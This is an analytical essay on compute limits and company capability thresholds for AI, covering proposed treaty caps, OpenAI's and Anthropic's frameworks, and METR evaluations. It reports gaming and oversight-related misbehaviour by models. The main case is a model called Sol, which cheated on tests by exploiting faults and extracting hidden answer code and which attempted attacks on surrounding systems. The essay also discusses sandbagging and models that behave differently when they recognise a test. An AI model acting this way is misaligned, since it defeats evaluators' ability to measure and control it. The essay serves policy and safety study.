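DeepSeek trained V3 with well under 10²⁵ FLOP, but that isn't evidence that it was avoiding the EU's threshold. The company released V3 more than seven months before the EU's duties began, and its limited supply of chips is a simpler explanation. Meta did respond to European regulation, but it kept a model out of the EU rather than making it smaller. In July 2024, it said it would not release its forthcoming model, which handled images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable.

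The largest developers have little reason to stay under the threshold, because they would have to accept a much weaker model to avoid some testing and reporting. A company already planning a run close to 10²⁵ operations might choose to stay under it. With H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The cost of evaluations and legal advice could matter to a company with that budget, and reducing the run by a tenth would make its model only slightly weaker.

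Researchers could check whether models cluster just below 10²⁵, as economists check whether taxpayers' reported incomes cluster just below tax thresholds, but they would have only a few dozen models, and outside estimates of compute could easily be wrong by more than the width of the cluster. The Commission is better placed to check. Companies must notify it only about models that reach the threshold, but most providers of smaller general-purpose models must also record their training compute in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

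## Would a ban on training above a compute limit permit everything below it?

The European and American thresholds add duties to large training runs but forbid none of them. Some researchers want governments to ban training above a set amount of compute. They fear that a developer will build an AI system that people cannot control, and may not realise this until the system exists. They want to prohibit building such a system, and would use training compute as a proxy for it.

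*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a finished model for that ability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its compute, but developers can't reliably predict those abilities before training.

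### Four proposed limits

The idea of a compute cap is a few years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) described a "pause button" that would work partly through limits built into chips. Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and the physicist Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), also proposed limits.

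*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and lists the limits in the four that specify one.

| Proposal | Below the first threshold | Between the thresholds | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Free below 10²² FLOP | Monitored, with prior approval | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
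| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate threshold listed | No such tier listed | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | No training licence below 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | No training licence below 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Koopmanschap co-wrote both their paper and the later survey, which treats 10²⁵ as a strict limit. But their paper's discussion of thresholds mentions 10²⁵ only as an example, from regulatory proposals, of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

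Miotti and colleagues would also limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰. These are roughly the peak 16-bit speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre wants a speed limit on finished models because he worries about AI that operates too quickly as well as AI that is too powerful. His limit would cover some of the computation that a training threshold leaves out, such as long reasoning before an answer.

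### Which models would each limit have allowed?

The next table applies the limits as if they had been in force when developers trained these models. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4. Scher and colleagues give the figures for the DeepSeek models and for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. GPT-3's total follows from its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

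| Model and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit of 10²⁴ (Scher and colleagues) | Limit of 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Limit of 10²⁷ (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
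| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with a licence |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with a licence |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with a licence |

The lowest limit would have stopped every model here except GPT-3, and the highest would have stopped none. The leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimate of training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether any has passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

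The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many are free to download, so a government could not take them back. It could still prevent large modifications, which is why the draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 0.3% of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's indicator for a significant modification is a third of the original compute, which for this model is about 130 times the draft treaty's limit.

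### Why the limits are a thousandfold apart

MIRI has explained its choice of 10²⁴ in a separate post. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a model that could do AI research on its own. Developers use formulas called "scaling laws" to predict how a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text will fall as compute rises. But it is hard to tell from those errors what a model will be able to do, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same.

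MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and training methods will improve in that time. It therefore set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute used to train the frontier models of 2025, even though it did not consider those models dangerous enough to threaten human control. MIRI admits it is still gambling that this much compute would not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty began.

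Aguirre proposes a higher limit for a narrower purpose, which is to prevent a runaway superintelligence. He doubts that the cap would stop a less extreme but still disruptive general AI unless it were quite low. He writes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and he would deal with the remaining danger through licensing and liability. His limit of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore doesn't imply that he considers a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP safe, although a company that trained one might well call it safe.

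A reader replying to MIRI's post pointed out that 10²⁴ is far below the European and Californian thresholds, and suggested that regulators had chosen theirs for political feasibility. A reporting threshold would normally be lower than a ban, but this ban is lower than the European reporting threshold, so it would forbid some models whose developers currently don't have to notify the European Commission.

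### What the proposals say about work below the limit

The draft treaty's ban on superintelligence applies at any amount of compute. Its first article forbids countries to develop superintelligence "by any means" or to permit activities that materially advance towards it. A government that knowingly let a laboratory pursue superintelligence through a series of small training runs would violate the treaty even if every run stayed below 10²² FLOP.

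Another article creates a presumption that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft contains no opposite presumption for development below them. In this respect it resembles the American finning law and Article 51 of the EU's AI Act.

Under one clause, however, countries and companies "may conduct" runs below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval" from the treaty's technical body. In von Wright's terms, this looks like a strong permission, and a laboratory could try to use it against the general ban. The more natural reading is that the clause only exempts small runs from inspection, but a final treaty would need to make that explicit.

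Proving a violation would be a bigger problem than wording the ban. No inspector would routinely look at small runs, so a violation would probably be discovered only through a whistleblower or an intelligence service. These uninspected runs would be modest, though. By the formula for dense models, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be under the limit but would still need approval, much as a Chinese order for H200s still needs an American licence. The developer would have to give the technical body access to its code and data and an estimate of the compute it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list. If the model showed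 worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause.

The two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require developers to have a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, but they set no numerical threshold for these. This would cover some of the improvements that a count of training compute misses, but someone would have to decide which modifications qualify.

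Aguirre would regulate models partly through liability. If a system combined high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, companies would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and executives might face criminal charges. Judges could also halt activities that were clearly dangerous. Systems that lacked at least one of the three properties would qualify for what he calls "safe harbors", but their developers would still have ordinary liability for fault. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, could still lose a lawsuit over a careless design.

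He adds that complying with later regulations could itself become the safe harbour. That would make his scheme more like *Geier*, in which meeting the federal standard protected Honda from a claim over a missing airbag. The protection might then continue after the evidence behind the rules had become outdated.

Al Ramiah and colleagues put more emphasis on making large runs technically impossible, for example through tamper-proof compute caps in hardware. Such a cap could stop a developer from exceeding the limit, but it could not distinguish dangerous smaller runs from safe ones. Regulators would need another way to enforce a general ban below the cap.

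### Lowering the limit

As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models under a fixed limit, so each of these proposals needs a way to lower it. In the draft treaty, the technical body's director-general could change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would need the approval of an executive council to last more than 30 days. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

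Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to loosen it. It does, but the veto can also keep an outdated limit in place. If the director-general cut the limit to 10²³ FLOP and one government objected, the limit would return to 10²⁴ after a month. I would reverse this default for emergency reductions, keeping the lower limit in force until both governments agreed to raise it.

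The technical body would learn when to lower the limit partly by testing models trained in the monitored tier. It would also watch for better ways of using existing models, since a new prompting method could make an old model much more capable without further training. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Suppose the best model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reaches a certain score on a broad set of tests, and a later model reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The panel would then have reason to cut the limit to a quarter of its current level. But by then somebody would already have trained the more efficient model legally. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and the margin would also help with this delay.

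Companies would object that the director-general could outlaw a planned training run overnight, after they had paid for the chips. The director-general would also have discretion to permit more training, since the technical body could authorise exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Both powers make the limit fit the danger better but also make it less predictable. A government that distrusted the director-general could suspect favouritism in either kind of decision.

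A lower limit is also harder to enforce, because more people can afford to break it and inspectors have to find smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. At 40% of peak speed, a 10,000-H100 facility would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only three days to reach 10²⁴. The estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single study using public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

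The draft treaty tries to solve this by tracking chips from the factory and requiring every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so tracking new chips is more realistic than finding all the old ones. Spreading hardware out may weaken the limits on cluster size.

Another reader of MIRI's post raised the possibility that 10²⁰ FLOP is enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many operations in little more than a day, so no inspection system could enforce a limit that low. MIRI's limit is useful only if the dangerous amount of compute is well above what people can assemble unnoticed.

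### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore also try to slow improvements in training methods. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training outside monitored facilities. Countries would forbid some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

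Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, steady progress would eventually make dangerous training possible on ordinary computers. They are unsure whether governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. Second, progress can come in jumps. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, which would make the limit almost irrelevant.

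The draft's restrictions on research could greatly hinder science. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", and they expect theirs to be fairly broad within AI. Scientists could not publish, fund or even teach prohibited work. Harmless applications would be difficult to separate from general advances, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a chatbot. A division of the technical body would decide which research to prohibit and could revise that decision later.

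In the United States, researchers could also challenge the restrictions as a violation of free speech. Scher and colleagues cite the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research as a precedent, but courts have not settled whether those rules are constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

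Enforcement would rely on interviews, informants and knowing who the researchers are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to developing the most advanced models. Governments could keep track of a group that size, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to notice a few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers.

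The research ban also requires the kind of judgment that the compute limit was meant to avoid. An inspector can add up operations without deciding whether a project is dangerous. To enforce the research ban, someone has to judge which ideas would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and scientists have to guess the outcome before they start work. Montana's drivers faced a similar uncertainty when the state required them to drive at a reasonable and prudent speed.

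### Would a limit make dangerous work respectable?

Opponents can argue that a fixed limit would do more harm than having none. If the world's governments signed a treaty to prevent superintelligence that set a compute limit, investors, courts and the public would probably treat training below it as safe. A company could answer its critics by pointing to the treaty. Governments that had spent years negotiating the limit might see little need for further rules, even as methods improved and training below it became more dangerous.

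AI companies want more capable models and can control how much compute they use, so they meet both conditions for moving up to a cap. The limit could also shift their effort toward efficiency. Once they could no longer compete by using more compute, they would have a strong reason to get more out of the amount allowed. Nvidia made a similar shift, to memory bandwidth, when export rules limited its chips' processing power.

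Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, because it made the great powers scrap dozens of their largest warships. But the treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and the signatories then built a new generation of cruisers at or near that weight, larger than most of the light cruisers they had built during the First World War.

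In the shark and payday loan cases, regulators could watch what people did within the limits for years and then change the rules. If uncontrollable AI is possible and somebody builds it under the compute limit, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. The limit could then be worse than no limit if it falsely reassured governments and they stopped monitoring what was built under it.

Supporters of a limit can reply that training below it is mostly lawful already, so the treaty would take away a freedom that companies now have and grant few new ones. It would weaken existing law only if it prevented countries from imposing stricter rules, as federal law prevented the states from doing in *Geier*. If a company trains at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when it would otherwise have used 5 × 10²⁶, the treaty has reduced its training.

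The limit would also delay the arrival of more capable systems. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft treaty would allow. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would take between five and six years to match what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve now. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would take about three and a half. Researchers could use those years to learn how to control more capable systems, and governments could improve inspections. Even if the research restrictions worked poorly, any slowing of efficiency gains would lengthen the delay.

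Inspectors also have no obvious alternative to measuring compute. The United States and China would probably not trust each other's opinion of whether a planned model was dangerous, and neither could test the model before it was trained. But they could count chips and operations. A ban that relied only on the words "do not build superintelligence" would let each government decide whether its own laboratories were complying.

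I find this reply persuasive for a low limit that comes with the other provisions. The reply holds only if governments act before developers have trained a dangerous model, because a limit on training does nothing about a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves, but companies have since released much more capable ones. If a model can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

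The reply is weaker for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A company could train a model with almost twice Grok 4's compute under this limit, so the ban might not delay anyone at first. Until developers reached the limit, protection would have to come from the licences that begin at 10²⁵ FLOP and from officials willing to refuse them.

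## Do capability thresholds avoid the problem?

Regulators count compute because nobody can test a model before it exists. Once a developer has a working model, it can test what the model does, and several companies have promised to add safeguards when the results reach a certain level, called a capability threshold. Fewer capable models should fall below a capability threshold than below a compute limit, because a good test would measure the abilities of a model like DeepSeek's V3 however little compute went into it.

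### From a danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from 2023, starts from severe harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that could make AI improve faster than people can control. For each, OpenAI's staff work out how the harm might come about and describe the ability a model would need to contribute to it.

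OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

For biological weapons, the danger at the High level is that people with little training could make a known weapon. A model therefore meets the threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests of whether the model gives useful technical help. It tests a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals, and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that it set in advance.

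The scores then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, the group considers whether the safeguards are good enough. These might include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, limiting who gets access and protecting the model against theft. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

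Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since version 3 (February 2026), it has presented its thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, alongside the company's own plans. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-2 covers help with new ones, and another threshold concerns AI research and development. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet that last threshold either with a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or with a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI.

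| Danger | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | CB-1 for known weapons, CB-2 for new ones |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Outside the main threat models |
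| Faster AI research | Is worth a mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles |

The thresholds in the last row differ widely between companies. A company whose progress had tripled because of AI would be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's speed test for Critical. The consequences of reaching the thresholds differ too. OpenAI's policy is to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic's threshold mostly leads to more monitoring, security work and reporting.

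### A score stands in for the ability

Nobody can directly observe whether a model would help a terrorist or run a research laboratory. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies", so a capability threshold still relies on a number that stands in for the capability itself. That number can change a great deal with the scoring method, as a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

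METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Sol a set of software tasks. METR knows roughly how long each task takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to about a day. It uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

Sol often got results by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task ruled out, which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

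A model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks would be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or within it, respectively.

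Sol's results differed much more than that. The final column applies an invented policy that requires developers to add safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, about a week's work for a person.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result with a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, though the interval just reaches 40 |
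| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, though the interval extends well below 40 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

The same model, on the same attempts, would need no extra safeguards under the first method but would need them under the other two. ICCAT's 5% limit on fins had a similar problem, because a catch could pass or fail depending on whether the inspector used live or dressed weight.

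Whether a test should count cheating as failure depends on the danger the threshold is meant to catch. It makes sense for a threshold on AI research, because a research assistant that fakes its results won't do much to speed up research. It makes less sense for a cybersecurity threshold, because getting at hidden files is close to the skill being tested.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours was far beyond what the tasks could reliably measure. Without a reliable figure, METR used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI to judge that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

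### What "below the threshold" permits

Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model's scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that it isn't High or Critical and "recommend no further action". OpenAI also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or modified version of a model found to be below High, unless there is reason to think the new version is significantly more capable.

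A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more explicit. It said Anthropic "may deploy or store a model if" the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". In form, this is one of von Wright's strong permissions, but Anthropic gave it to itself, so the permission couldn't exempt the company from the EU's AI Act or protect it from a lawsuit. It also didn't cover a model just under a threshold, because such a model wouldn't be "sufficiently far away".

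OpenAI's definition of severe harm also wouldn't cover the harm from a model that could help someone kill several hundred people. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms, so it doesn't treat them as acceptable, but the framework's thresholds wouldn't require any safeguards against them.

A model that crosses a threshold isn't banned either. OpenAI can release a High model, or even a Critical one, once it decides the safeguards are sufficient, so these thresholds are triggers, in the terms used for road laws.

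Payday lenders had to change their prices to benefit from a cap, and cyclists had to change their blood composition. An AI developer that wrote its own threshold has a reason to conclude that a strong model is still below it, or to raise the threshold, but little reason to make the model weaker.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed public example of a company responding to a model that may be near the top of its own capability scale. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model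 could act through software tools.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the test is too easy, and the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This evidence is much closer to the stated danger than a benchmark score, because the threshold describes almost exactly that kind of attack.

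OpenAI decided at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough to release the model, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra complied with. Its framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the announcement didn't state the minimum acceptable score on these tests.

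Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work and let the rest continue under new controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra Critical. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on whether the new controls met the required standard, which OpenAI itself judged.

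Anthropic reached a more favourable finding on Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the document published with the model gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate doesn't exclude a doubling, so a company using OpenAI's August test, which was whether it could rule the threshold out, might have treated the threshold as crossed.

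Seven weeks after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner reports that the announcement was in a 10 November filing for the company's planned stock market listing. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold can apply to a company's progress across several models, even if no single model meets it.

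### Companies that judge themselves

The months before that filing show how hard it is for outsiders to check such a finding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report told the public AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also put the central estimate just below 2, but added that a speedup above 2 was plausible.

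METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, which means a company makes 1.97 years of ordinary progress in one year. That is 11 days short of the threshold, and no available measurement is accurate enough to detect that difference.

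According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so Anthropic's conclusion may have been right. But a reader told "not yet" would not have known how close the company was.

METR's wider investigation, published in November, estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive at their own work. If Anthropic had defined its threshold as a doubling of productivity, the staff estimates would have put it far above that threshold. It chose the pace of progress instead, which is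 more closely tied to the danger but slower to measure because a model's scores arrive after the research that produced it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That danger is real, but because of the redactions, members of the public have to trust METR's reading of figures they can't see.

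METR's test of Sol was also limited, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

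### Rewriting the thresholds

Companies have revised these policies repeatedly, sometimes shortly before or after a model came close to a line.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its AI research threshold in two |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped rating persuasion, and dropped the levels below High |
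| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to stop |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from recommendations for the industry |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its thresholds for AI research and for new weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Promised to revise its framework as Astra neared Critical |

After OpenAI's decision on persuasion, no result in a persuasion test could trigger safeguards under its framework. The decision looks suspicious at first because OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" in that category, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and the next level was High. But OpenAI gave a reasonable explanation, which was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole had to deal with much of the problem. It also kept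 its ban on using its products for political manipulation.

Anthropic's AI research threshold became harder to reach. According to the change log on Anthropic's website, the lower of the two research thresholds in the March 2025 version was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. By late 2026, Zinner lists only replacing the entire research staff and doubling the rate of progress. A model that could do only a junior researcher's job would have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one.

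A company can also leave the threshold alone and weaken the requirements it triggers. In May 2025, Anthropic changed ASL-3, the protections it required for models past its weapons threshold. The previous version had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers those protections had to guard against. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a clarification. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

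The largest change came with version 3. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in thezvi, includes a critic's accusation that the company abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. A threshold that a company may cross whenever its rivals do gives the public much less protection, though Anthropic can fairly answer that stopping alone might hand the lead to less careful competitors.

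Revisions can also strengthen a framework. The first row of the table added a threshold, and Anthropic's more precise wording later made METR's objection possible. "Dramatic acceleration" could mean almost anything, but two years of progress in one gave METR a figure to check. OpenAI had also stated in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra arrived before the update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new reviews at each stage of development. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is not known to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

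### When a model's behaviour depends on the test

A test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging" as a problem for further research. The term refers to a model's results in a safety test differing significantly from its performance in real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a better test or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

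METR observed Sol reasoning extensively about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured by the model's obvious misbehaviour, because OpenAI had evidently been able to detect it. If a later model misbehaved much less, it could be safer, or training could have made its misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists as a limit of its safety argument that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

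This makes one of OpenAI's results for Astra hard to interpret. OpenAI set up tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's training worked, and other tests of whether Astra respected restrictions supported this. But a model that behaved well only when its surroundings looked like a test would also have attempted no attacks.

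An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a shark's fins weigh the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Capability thresholds are therefore more like the blood limits in cycling, where riders could dilute their blood before a check and officials responded with unannounced tests over several years. AI developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use, as OpenAI now does for Astra.

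### Making the line err towards caution

Many of these problems are less serious if a company treats doubt as a reason to act. Under an ordinary threshold, safeguards begin when the best estimate reaches the line. A cautious developer could begin when the top of the confidence interval does:

add safeguards if upper estimate ≥ threshold.

With the invented 40-hour threshold, the method of counting cheating would no longer determine whether Sol needs safeguards. Sol would need them under all three scoring methods, because even the lowest result has an interval reaching 40 hours.

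OpenAI has used a version of this rule. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a later model scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In its August 2026 announcement on Astra, it applied the same reasoning to the Critical level and imposed restrictions more than three weeks before it was sure whether Astra had reached that level. Anthropic's November finding was also precautionary, since it rested on expected progress and no existing model had met the threshold.

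Caution has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. And if a company classes every new model as High, the label no longer helps anyone decide which models need the most attention.

Outside testing can also correct a company's favourable assessment of itself. An earlier METR review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic then gave METR much wider access for the autumn investigation, and changed its own assessment within days of the results. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the change, because Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold.

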